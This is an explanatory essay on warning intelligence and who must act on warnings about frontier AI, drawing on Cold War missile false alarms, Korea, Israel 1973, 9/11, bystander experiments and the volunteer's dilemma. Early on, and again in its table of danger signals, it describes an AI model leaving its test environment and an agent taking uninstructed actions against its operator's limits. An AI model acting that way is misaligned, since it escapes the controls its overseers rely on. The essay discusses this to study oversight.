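# Who receives warnings about frontier AI risk, and who must act on them

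## What a warning is and who it is for

Warning intelligence is the work of telling decision-makers about a coming danger early enough for them to act. Armed forces and intelligence services specialised in it during the Cold War, when the danger was usually an attack by another state. In the 2020s, company staff, researchers and officials began to warn about the most capable AI systems, which are trained and operated by a small number of companies known as frontier developers. These warnings cover both things that have already gone wrong and what future systems might be able to do. People disagree about who ought to receive them and whether any recipient has to act.

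At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the command post of the US Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The staff called NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack, which had no indication of a launch. The SAC duty controller ordered the bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater's (1980) report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, attributes the error to a faulty circuit that had been writing the number 2 into a routine message where there should have been zeros.

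An employee of an AI company might read the logs of a safety test and find that the model has left its test environment, the closed set of computers it was meant to stay in, and has been sending commands to an outside machine. Events of this kind occurred in 2026. She can tell her manager and the security team, who can probably shut the model down. But she may not know whether the company has to inform a government, which office to inform, or whether anyone there could order the company to do more than it already has. The answers differ by country and company.

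### Strategic and tactical warning

*Warning Intelligence* (1987) draws on Cynthia Grabo's 30 years as a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. She dates the specialty to the late 1940s, when analysts began to list the steps a state would probably take before going to war and to watch for them. After the North Korean attack of June 1950 largely surprised Washington, the intelligence agencies set up a joint Watch Committee, which met at least weekly for 25 years and reported directly to senior intelligence and policy officials.

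Grabo distinguishes two kinds of warning by how much time they leave. Tactical warning comes when an attack is under way, or so close that the attacker cannot call its forces back. It serves military commanders and leaves policymakers virtually no time to plan. Strategic warning comes early enough for military, political or diplomatic countermeasures, and Grabo holds that only this kind really helps policymakers. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025), a review of how scholars judge warnings, instead distinguishes the two by content, with strategic warnings concerning the emergence of an important threat and tactical warnings concerning the timing, method, perpetrators and target of a particular event. Official usage is looser still. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US military instruction, which newer rules may have replaced, and finds that its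 definition of strategic warning ranges from minutes to longer than days before hostilities.

On either definition, the log that the AI employee found is a tactical warning. A forecast that models will be able to run such operations unaided in two years is a strategic warning, and it calls for a recipient with different powers. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, writing for KCSI, an intelligence-studies centre at King's College London, give an example from Norway. Norwegian lawmakers received a strategic warning that Russia wanted to obtain sensitive technology by buying companies, and responded by giving the government broad powers to intervene. Less than three years later, in March 2021, the government used those powers to stop a Russian purchase of the engine maker Bergen Engines. Without the lawmakers' earlier response, the government would have had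 much less power to block the sale when it received the later, more specific warning.

### The customer, and what counts as a response

In intelligence work, the "customer" is the person or office an analyst writes for. With most intelligence, the customer can read a report, learn something and put it away, but Grabo treats warning as different in kind. She calls it an axiom that a warning is useless if it stays in the analyst's mind; the decision-maker must receive it, know that he has been warned, and trust the source enough to act. The National Intelligence University (2024), a US government institution, includes the same requirement in its account, in which intelligence services communicate threats to prompt and enable "an informed response".

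Grønning and Stenslie agree that a warning, unlike most intelligence, needs some response from the decision-maker before it can succeed, but they count a conscious and informed decision to take no countermeasures as a response. Grabo goes further where vital interests are at stake, and wants action that prevents the danger or at least reduces it. Yet she also explains why a sensible leader might hold back, because a large mobilisation is expensive, alarms the public, and may provoke the attack it was meant to deter. Her position and theirs differ less in practice than in theory, since both require someone to take in the warning and weigh it.

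An official who studies a worrying test result from an AI model and leaves the model running may have made the right decision, because withdrawing it costs the developer money and may give a competitor an advantage. But outsiders can't tell this official from one who never opened the message and so made no decision, unless someone has to record that a decision was made.

According to Grabo, analysts normally warn through a series of reports, each a judgement of probability, rather than a single clear-cut alarm. Too many early alarms make people doubt the last one. Even a low probability can justify action. She thinks that if analysts had judged in early December 1941 that there was even a 10 per cent chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), on why intelligence failures are inevitable, adds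 that analysis and decision influence each other rather than simply following in sequence. A customer's questions and expectations therefore shape the warning that customer receives.

### A four-part test

Many offices may hear of a danger. In the terms used here, an office that somebody tells is a recipient, whether or not it can act. A mandated decision-maker is a recipient that meets four conditions:

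1. Told: somebody has a duty to inform the office.
2. Empowered: the office can lawfully and practically do something that would reduce the danger.
3. Bound to decide: it must reach a decision by a set time, though the decision may be to do nothing.
4. Answerable: it must account for the decision to someone else.

The test is this reference's own, although each of its parts has a counterpart in the work of the writers discussed here. The American missile-warning system, as Hart and Goldwater described it in 1980, shows how the test works.

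Satellites and the coastal radars that looked for submarine-launched missiles sent their data straight to all four main command posts, and NORAD sent them its own analysis. NORAD also transmitted filler messages continuously so that each post would notice if a line went dead. The 2011 instruction that Hayes studied lists the users the system serves, including the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Canadian government. It also makes the NORAD commander responsible for assessing a threat and warning both governments.

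In 1980, an ambiguous signal could lead to a series of up to three conferences, each including people with more power to act. The command posts first held a missile display conference, which ended when the NORAD commander judged whether a threat to North America existed. If he thought one possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who could order steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 display conferences on possible threats in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, besides thousands of routine ones. There were four threat assessment conferences over the same 18 months, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

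The senators mention no written deadline, but the missiles' flight time set a limit of about 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile and less for one fired from a submarine. Part of the system was still slow. According to an official memo in the National Security Archive's collection, SAC alerted its crews in under two minutes, but the duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre called the first conference only after false data had appeared on his own screen, twelve minutes after the data reached SAC. As for the fourth condition, the chairman of the Senate committee ordered an inquiry two weeks after a second false alarm on 6 June, and NORAD changed its message format and added checks on what it sent out.

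The missile case passes the test, with some reservations. Both alarms in June 1980 were false, so they show that trained people could reject bad data, but not how they would have handled a real attack. Hart and Goldwater doubted whether the controllers could have coped with a genuine launch that followed a burst of stray data. Missile warning is also an unusually well-defined problem, with one kind of danger, a physical signature and little time to respond. Much strategic warning inside government would fail the test. The Watch Committee told powerful people a great deal, but in Grabo's account, nothing obliged them to decide anything by a given date. A former US intelligence officer argues in The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, that no single office in governments or large companies has the authority to turn a warning into preventive action. He calls the result the warning paradox.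 A failure to act in time on a warning that did arrive is more commonly called the warning-response gap.

### What AI signals look like, and who receives them

A danger signal is any evidence that an AI system could cause, or has caused, serious harm. Missile warning dealt with one kind of signal, while AI produces at least six, and people discover them in different places.

| Danger signal | What it looks like | Who usually sees it first |
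|---|---|---|
| Test result | A model shows in a trial that it can find and exploit security holes | The developer's testers, or a government testing body with early access |
| Incident | A criminal uses a model in an attack, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) takes significant actions that nobody instructed, against limits its operator set | The developer, or the victim |
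| Near miss | An event stops short of an incident but could foreseeably have become one | The team running the system, and often nobody else |
| Theft | An intruder copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | The developer's security staff, or an intelligence agency |
| Insider's report | An employee alleges that managers ignored a risk | A colleague, a regulator, a legislator or a journalist |
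| Forecast | Researchers estimate what systems will be able to do in some years | The forecasters and their readers |

The second kind of incident in the table, in which an agent acts against its operator's limits, is a control incident. The employee's discovery is an example. The third column depends mainly on who holds the model and its logs. A developer will normally see test results, incidents and near misses before any official does, and can keep a near miss to itself more easily than an attack with a victim.

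Five groups may receive such signals:

- Developers run the models and can restrict them or switch them off.
- Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
- Regulators enforce existing law, and can demand information or impose penalties as far as that law allows.
- Legislatures hold hearings, and can create powers that no office yet has.
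- Security agencies deal with theft, cyberattacks and the activities of foreign states.

### The problem of many hands

Sending a warning to several recipients can blur responsibility for what follows. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern government does, so it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. In the AI example, one engineer may have set up the network, another may have chosen the test, a manager may have fixed the date, and an official may have filed a summary of an earlier warning. Each did a little, so it would be unfair to blame any one of them for the whole.

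Thompson argued that people are personally responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped to cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. He rejected both of the usual answers, that the person at the top takes the blame or that the whole organisation does. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuses that officials offer. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because, if it cleared one person, it would clear everybody in turn. Ignorance fails when the official should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Officials who say they had no choice usually had choices but disliked them.

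Thompson still concedes that a large organisation can do more harm than the sum of what its members did wrong. He proposes that an organisation designate particular people in advance to watch over its structure and make or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail to do so. He admits the irony that this creates more hands, though with better-defined duties. The four-part test applies the same idea to a single warning, because officials who have been warned cannot plead ignorance, and those with the power to act cannot easily plead compulsion.

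Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but he notes that the two conflict, because inside knowledge tends to come from friendships with insiders. The conflict is worse in AI, where the people who know most about a frontier model work for the company that sells it.

*An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) argues that conclusions about shortfalls of responsibility "in principle" are premature and result mainly from a faulty method. The paper addresses whether people can assign blame correctly afterwards, so it is less useful to someone who needs to know at the time which of five offices will decide.

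### The claim under test

The claim at issue has two halves. The first is that AI has no mandated decision-maker, meaning that no office passes all four parts of the test for serious danger signals from frontier AI. Laws and company policies can settle this country by country, and a single office that passed, even for one kind of signal, would narrow the claim. The second is that someone would have acted sooner or differently if such an office had existed. This causal claim is much harder to establish, since nobody can rerun an incident with one in place.

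Betts's work gives a reason to doubt the second half. In a 1978 article he argued that organisational reforms cannot prevent strategic intelligence failures, because authorities often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. His book *Surprise Attack* (1982) argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings they receive. A named customer can disbelieve a warning as easily as anyone else, and several did between 1950 and 2001.

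The former officer in The Cipher Brief proposes a different remedy for similar failures. He blames poor training in reading probabilities, the lack of anyone responsible for turning warnings into decisions, and incentives, since acting on a false alarm visibly hurts whoever acted, while the harm from ignoring a true one falls on everybody. He wants a specific position to carry that responsibility, with its holder's performance measured on it. His evidence includes his own corporate team's forecast of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which was accurate to within a day and after which the company moved its people in time. Governments with equally good warning imposed their heaviest sanctions only after the invasion began. However, this is his own account of his success, and moving staff out of a region costs a company far less than early sanctions cost a government. A fairer comparison would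 be between two offices that faced the same choice at a similar cost, one required to make a decision and the other not.

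## Warnings to commanders and heads of government, 1950 to 2001

Only some of the people who received Cold War warnings had to act on them. Duty officers on the American missile-warning system had standing orders for what to do when a particular signal appeared. The commanders and heads of government above them had far more power and received many warnings, but no rule required them to decide by a given time.

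### The Watch Committee and the National Indications Center

In 1954 the Watch Committee, which the United States relied on for strategic warning, gained a permanent staff called the National Indications Center. The staff worked in the Pentagon with analysts from the member agencies and collected reports of possible signs of an attack by the Soviet Union or its allies. The committee then agreed on a short statement of whether an attack seemed likely, which went to the heads of the agencies and then to senior officials.

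The committee's job ended there, and its readers did not have to act. The government abolished both bodies in 1975. From 1978 to 2011 it had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, whose task, according to Ikani, was to warn explicitly of developments of major concern. Nobody held an equivalent post for responding to those warnings.

### How a missile alarm rose towards the president

The lower levels had much less freedom in handling missile warnings. Hart and Goldwater found that until June 1980, the duty officer at SAC was instructed to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of a missile attack. If NORAD rated the chance of an attack as medium or high, a threat assessment conference led directly to a missile attack conference, which would bring in the president.

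At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command center telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. A West Coast radar had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In a memo to Brzezinski that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) explained that the duty officer should technically have called a different conference, NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and General Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

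The radar had actually picked up a falling rocket body. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom had wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought he had left. The duty officer was right about the missile, but he had skipped a step the procedure required. Even here, the duty to tell somebody more senior depended on one person's judgement.

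Five weeks later, on 9 November, a test scenario of a mass attack appeared on the live display at NORAD, showing more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. According to Brown's explanation to Carter, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were detecting nothing, and the conference ruled out an attack in less than six minutes, so nobody needed to call a missile attack conference. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) recommended that the president see Brown's explanation.

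By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports these details and the complaint that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, made to Carter. Brezhnev was especially worried by press reports that nobody had informed America's top leaders at the time. Brown, however, thought trained people had stopped the alarm at the right level.

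The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted longer. Brown described the sequence of events to Carter in a memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes after the first false display at SAC | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, then 200. No other command center shows any. |
| Under 2 | SAC orders crews to their aircraft to start engines. |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles. |
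| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200. The duty officer calls a missile display conference. |
| Between 12 and 32 | The display shows 220 missiles that have supposedly already landed. The duty officer moves up to a threat assessment conference. NORAD reports that there is no attack. |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends. |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert. |

Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer called the larger conference to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening it triggered other procedures. Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off because a threat assessment conference was in session, and it left the ground after the NORAD commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

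Carter seems to have come closest to receiving one of these alarms in an episode from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA. The Archive reproduces the passage. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning and told him that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski knew that the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation, but he chose to wait for confirmation before waking him. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates the call to 9 November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, because SAC's first false display appeared at 2:26 a.m.

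The same fault returned on 6 June. The duty officer called a display conference after two minutes, NORAD reported no confidence in the data, and SAC stood its crews down after 17 minutes. Official records differ on how far this alarm rose. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), from GAO, the audit office of Congress, records a threat assessment conference, while the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) puts the alarm one level lower.

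Afterwards the Air Force changed the order to SAC's duty officer, which had required him to send crews to their aircraft automatically. Under most conditions he now had to compare NORAD's data with data straight from the sensors before doing so. Brown had told Carter that he did not want repeated false alarms to lead people to ignore a real one.

Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the office that judges whether an attack is under way separate from the office that responds. Everyone they asked agreed, because the two jobs involve different considerations and both would have to be done at a moment of great pressure, but the senators admitted that the question had received little or no formal study. An AI developer combines the two jobs when it tests its own model and then decides whether to release it.

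### Korea, 1950

On 3 October 1950 Washington learned that Zhou Enlai, China's premier, had told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line between North and South Korea. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought Zhou was bluffing. On 12 October the CIA advised President Truman that full-scale Chinese intervention was possible but not probable that year. Three days later, on Wake Island, Truman asked General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, how likely China was to intervene. MacArthur said there was very little chance, and predicted that Chinese troops would be slaughtered if they tried to reach Pyongyang.

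Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu river into Korea on about 19 October. Before the end of the month, MacArthur's forces were taking Chinese prisoners. At the start of November, Chinese units mauled an American cavalry regiment at Unsan, then broke off contact. On 8 November the CIA estimated that 30,000 to 40,000 Chinese soldiers were in Korea. The Joint Chiefs suggested to MacArthur that his mission might need to be re-examined. He objected, and the National Security Council left his orders unchanged. On 24 November he launched what he hoped would be the final offensive. The Chinese, who by then had about 300,000 men in Korea, counter-attacked the next day and drove his forces back below the 38th parallel.

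Truman and MacArthur both received the warnings, and either could have stopped the advance. An order of 9 October came close to meeting the third part of the test, because it told MacArthur what to do if major Chinese units appeared. He was to continue for as long as he judged that his forces had a reasonable chance of success. However, the order set no date for that judgement and left it to MacArthur, who was confident that the Chinese would not come. He answered to Truman, who dismissed him in April 1951 for publicly opposing the president's policy, not for his reading of the warnings.

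### Israel, 1973

On 25 September 1973, King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, and warned her that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Israeli military intelligence, led by Eli Zeira, thought war was unlikely because its analysts believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. On 5 October, as Soviet families were leaving Egypt and Syria, Israel put its regular army on high alert, but the government did not yet call up the reservists on whom its ground defence depended.

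That night an Egyptian source in London told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come the next day. The message reached Israel's leaders before dawn. David Elazar, the chief of staff, asked for a full mobilisation and a pre-emptive air strike. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, wanted a smaller call-up and no strike. At a meeting soon after eight, Meir approved a call-up of roughly 100,000 reservists and refused the strike, because she feared that Israel would lose American support if it fired first. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon. The reserves needed two or three days to reach the front in strength.

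Meir therefore decided within hours of the first warning that convinced her. She had the same power on 25 September and 5 October, but her advisers were telling her that war was improbable, and no rule required her to decide before they changed their minds.

The Agranat Commission, an official inquiry, reported in April 1974. It recommended removing Elazar and Zeira and did not hold Meir or Dayan directly responsible. The public was angry at Meir and Dayan too, and Meir resigned within days. Israel had a head of government who could act and who was accountable, at least politically, but the commission found that Israeli law did not clearly divide powers and duties among the cabinet, the defence minister and the chief of staff.

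### The United States, summer 2001

The 9/11 Commission, an independent bipartisan inquiry that reported in July 2004, found that intelligence about a coming al-Qaeda attack surged in the spring and summer of 2001. The director of central intelligence, George Tenet, told the commissioners that "the system was blinking red". Many people heard about the threat. On 5 July, White House counterterrorism staff called in domestic agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration, the Coast Guard, Customs and the immigration service. Some of the officials who came understood that they could brief their superiors but could not send advisories to their field offices.

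On 6 August 2001, President Bush's daily intelligence brief included an item titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he had understood the item as historical. The commission found no sign that he and his top advisers discussed the possibility of an attack inside the country again before 11 September.

Other warnings did not get that far. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix suggested that the bureau look into possible al-Qaeda followers at American flight schools. He addressed his memo to managers at headquarters, but the commissioners found that they did not see it until after the attacks. In August agents in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student they suspected of planning a hijacking. Tenet heard about the case, but nobody connected it with the summer's threat reports.

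The 9/11 Commission concluded that the domestic agencies never mobilised because they had neither direction nor a plan. Each held part of the necessary power. The aviation agency could change the rules for airlines, the FBI could open investigations, and the immigration service could stop people at the border. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, could bring the agencies together but could not give them orders. The president received the warning and had the power to act on it. Below him, many people received warnings, but no office had the duty to decide what the country should do about an attack at home, and the commissioners repeatedly asked witnesses at their hearings who the "quarterback" was.

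Offices abroad did react that summer. Embassies tightened security, the US Navy moved ships out of port in Bahrain, and Tenet asked foreign intelligence services to help disrupt al-Qaeda cells. Commanders and ambassadors overseas were already responsible for protecting their own people and had procedures for a higher alert. This supports the view that a response is more likely when someone is clearly responsible for it. But most of the reporting pointed to targets overseas, so those offices also had more relevant warnings, which may also explain why they reacted. The commissioners wrote that they could not know whether any single step, or series of steps, would have defeated the plotters.

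### Degrees of success and failure

Writers on intelligence usually call such episodes warning failures, and Ikani objects to the label. A government may understand a threat well and fail to pass the news on, or pass it on promptly to a leader who will not listen. She therefore rates a warning on three dimensions, each of which runs from success to failure:

- Analytical: whether analysts produced clear, timely warnings that someone could act on.
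- Process: whether the warnings travelled through the organisation to the people who needed them.
- Political: how receptive decision-makers were, and how they responded.

She applies this to the COVID-19 pandemic in the United Kingdom, Russian interference in the 2016 US election and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. She uses 23 public records, including inquiry reports and leaked documents, to trace which warnings went to whom and when. In all three cases, results varied across the dimensions, and success on one dimension could conflict with success on another. The cases are meant to show how the method works, not to serve as a controlled comparison.

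Her scheme distinguishes Korea, Israel and 2001 more usefully than the word "failure" does. In 1950 the channels to Truman worked well enough, but the analysis was wrong on the crucial point and MacArthur resisted evidence against his plan. In Israel the analysis was poor until the last night, when the warning reached Meir quickly and she acted on it. In 2001 American analysts were right about who would attack but did not know where, when or how, and the worst breakdown was in passing fragments of information between agencies. The scheme does not directly measure whether a leader is obliged to respond. A leader who listens carefully but need not decide and one who listens because a rule requires an answer would both score well for receptiveness.

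Earlier scholars explained warning failures in different ways. In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter blamed the difficulty of picking out true signals from many irrelevant ones. Betts, writing in the 1970s and 1980s, focused on leaders who disbelieve good estimates. In 1997 Alexander George and Jane Holl, who were studying how to prevent wars after the Cold War, described a warning-response problem. Governments often had early notice of a conflict, but responding meant accepting certain losses now to avert uncertain harm later. This trade-off is the core of what people now call the warning-response gap.

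Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a Hoover Institution paper, list reasons why leaders who received a warning are still surprised. The warning may have come too early, seemed improbable or not fitted their agenda, or they may have been dealing with more immediate threats. A duty to decide by a set date would help most when leaders put a warning aside for more pressing business, and much less when they have read and rejected it.

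In Korea and Israel, analysts told the leaders they served that war was unlikely, so the former intelligence officer in The Cipher Brief goes too far when he writes that the bottleneck is "rarely analytical". If a rule had forced Meir to decide on 5 October, she might well have formally decided not to mobilise.

### What the cases can support

In Korea and Israel, having a named customer with full power was not enough. In the United States in 2001, the president was also a named customer, but on the commissioners' account, the lack of an office in charge of the domestic response mattered. These findings are compatible because an office that has to decide can decide wrongly, and without one a warning may not lead to a decision.

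The evidence for even this much is thin. People study Korea, the 1973 war and 11 September because they went wrong, and Ikani notes that research on warning has concentrated on isolated failures. Nobody has assembled a comparable set of warnings that leaders handled well, so we cannot say how often a named customer acts in time. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the signals that mattered look clearer than they were. There is also no control group, so we cannot tell whether a statute obliging Israel's prime minister to rule on mobilisation within a day of Hussein's visit would have changed the outcome.

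Successful warnings are also hard to recognise. In spring 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt was about to attack. Elazar took them seriously and raised the army's readiness at considerable expense, though Zeira thought war was unlikely. No attack came, so Zeira seemed right, and his opinion counted for more in October. Egypt may have postponed the war for its own reasons, or Israel's preparations may have helped persuade it to wait. If the preparations did help, the warning had worked, and those who gave it lost credibility as a result.

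## Experiments and models of shared responsibility

The historical cases have no control group, but psychologists and economists can run controlled experiments that vary only how many people know about a problem. Most participants are students, and they have little at stake. The experiments are still useful because they separate two easily confused questions: whether each person becomes less likely to act when others could act too, and whether it becomes less likely that anyone acts.

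### The seizure experiment

The New York Times reported that at least 38 people watched a man murder Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 and that none of them called the police. Researchers later found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses, but the story led the psychologists Darley and Latané to ask whether the number of witnesses could itself keep people from helping. They tested the idea on students at New York University in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968).

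Each participant sat alone in a small room and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants could not find out what anyone else was doing. Some believed that they alone had heard the seizure, while others believed that one or four other people had heard it too. An assistant sat at the end of the corridor, and the experimenters timed how long each participant took to leave the room. They stopped the experiment after six minutes.

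| Other witnesses, as the participant believed | Participants | Reported before the victim's voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Everyone who believed they were the only witness eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Those who did not report it did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided when the experiment ended. Participants in the larger groups also said that the presence of others had not affected them, but the results contradict this. An official who sincerely denies relying on other offices could be wrong in the same way.

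The victim needs only one witness to help. If each of n witnesses independently helps by a given time with probability P, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − P)^n. With five witnesses who each have a 31 per cent chance of helping, the victim has an 84 per cent chance of help by the time his voice cuts out, almost the same as the 85 per cent he has with one witness. But help comes later from the group. After 45 seconds a lone witness had helped in about half of the cases, while Darley and Latané calculated that a group of five would not yet have helped at all. A minute's delay matters a great deal when a missile is in the air. Organisations work more slowly than students, so the equivalent delay among agencies could be days or weeks.

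### Later studies and street cameras

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 independent results from more than 7,700 participants in studies published from the 1960s to 2010. On average, the presence of other people reduced helping modestly, by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The effect was weaker when people perceived the situation as dangerous, when the bystanders knew one another, and when the other bystanders were real participants instead of actors told to stay passive.

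The British Psychological Society described an experiment led by Peter Fischer that shows how much danger can affect whether bystanders help. Participants watched a man on a screen become aggressive towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, half of the participants who watched alone went to help, but only 6 per cent did so when they sat with a supposed fellow participant who shrugged and did not want to get involved. When the man was large and strong, 44 per cent of those watching alone helped, as did 40 per cent of those sitting with the other person. The usual explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency sooner and more clearly. An early danger signal from an AI system, such as a few odd lines in a test log, is seldom that clear, so people may respond to it more as they did to the small man.

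Evidence from street conflicts seems at first to contradict the laboratory findings. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present, and between three and four tried to calm the conflict or help the victim. The odds that somebody would intervene rose by a factor of 1.1 with each additional bystander.

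These results do not refute the bystander effect, because Philpot and colleagues did not measure whether each person would have been more willing to help alone. They also defined intervention broadly enough to include a calming gesture, and the cameras covered nightlife and business districts. Still, most victims got some help, and they were more likely to get it when more people were present. Philpot and colleagues also cite a 2008 reanalysis of older experiments in which larger groups gave more help when the bystanders were apart but knew about one another. Government offices are more like those bystanders than like a crowd. But anyone in the street can see whether a fight has stopped, whereas an official who receives a test report may be unable to see whether another office has dealt with it.

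### The volunteer's dilemma

Economists explain the same reluctance without appealing to confusion or embarrassment. *Let George Do It* quotes Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that larger groups are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of something that benefits all their members. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) formalized the problem as a simple game and linked it to Darley and Latané's diffusion of responsibility.

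N players decide at the same time, without talking, whether to act. If at least one acts, everybody receives a benefit b. Each player who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, everybody gets nothing. Each player would therefore like somebody else to act, but would rather act than have nobody act.

Suppose that every player acts with the same probability p. A player who acts receives b − c for certain. A player who waits receives b only if at least one of the other N − 1 players acts, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(N−1). Players will choose at random between the two only if both are worth the same to them:

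b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

Rearranging gives (1 − p)^(N−1) = c/b, so each player stays idle with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N of them stay idle is therefore

(1 − p)^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

As N grows, the exponent falls from 2 towards 1, and because c/b is less than 1, the chance that nobody acts rises. If acting costs a fifth of the benefit, two players each act with a probability of 80 per cent, and neither acts 4 per cent of the time. Six players each act with a probability of about 28 per cent, and nobody acts about 14.5 per cent of the time. The chance that nobody acts stays below 20 per cent however many players join. Each player gains b − c on average, the same as they would get by always acting.

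The game also has N other equilibria, in each of which exactly one player acts and the rest wait. These are better for the group, since somebody always acts and only one player bears the burden, but players who cannot talk cannot coordinate on one. A law that names one office would settle who acts, and that office would want to act because it would know that nobody else was going to. This is the clearest theoretical argument for a mandated decision-maker, but it assumes that the office itself gains more from acting than it loses. A regulator that expects lawsuits and political attacks if it restricts a model, and little credit if it prevents a harm that nobody sees, may do nothing even when it knows that nobody else will act.

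Collecting offers and then picking one agency to act would not necessarily solve the problem. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that even when only one volunteer has to act, the chance that nobody volunteers still rises with the number of players.

Real offices differ in expertise, power and exposure to criticism. When players differ, the equilibrium in which they all choose at random leads to the odd prediction that those who lose most by acting, relative to what they gain, will act most often. Diekmann's experiment in *Cooperation in an asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game* apparently contradicted this. Thomas Schelling's theory of focal points, in which people settle on whatever choice stands out to all of them, fitted the data better, although Diekmann still observed some diffusion of responsibility. *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility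 Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2018) presents differences between players as a way out of the problem. An obvious candidate may therefore step forward without being formally appointed. In AI that would often be the developer, which can restrict the model most easily but also loses most by doing so.

### How people play the game

In the laboratory, large groups do better than the model predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had participants play in groups of 2 to 12. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but, contrary to the theory, the share of groups with no volunteer fell as groups grew. Adding random variation to players' choices in the model can explain this, because someone in a large group is then likely to volunteer even when careful calculation would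 favor waiting.

*Yes, I'll do it* (Kopányi-Peuker, 2018) tested 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia, in groups of 3, 15, 39 and about 100. Each played once for real money. The benefit was 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8. Among groups of three, 67 per cent had a volunteer at the lower cost and 41 per cent at the higher. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. For groups of 15, the formula above predicts a volunteer only about 52 per cent of the time at the lower cost and 21 per cent at the higher. There were only 16 groups of 15 or more, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

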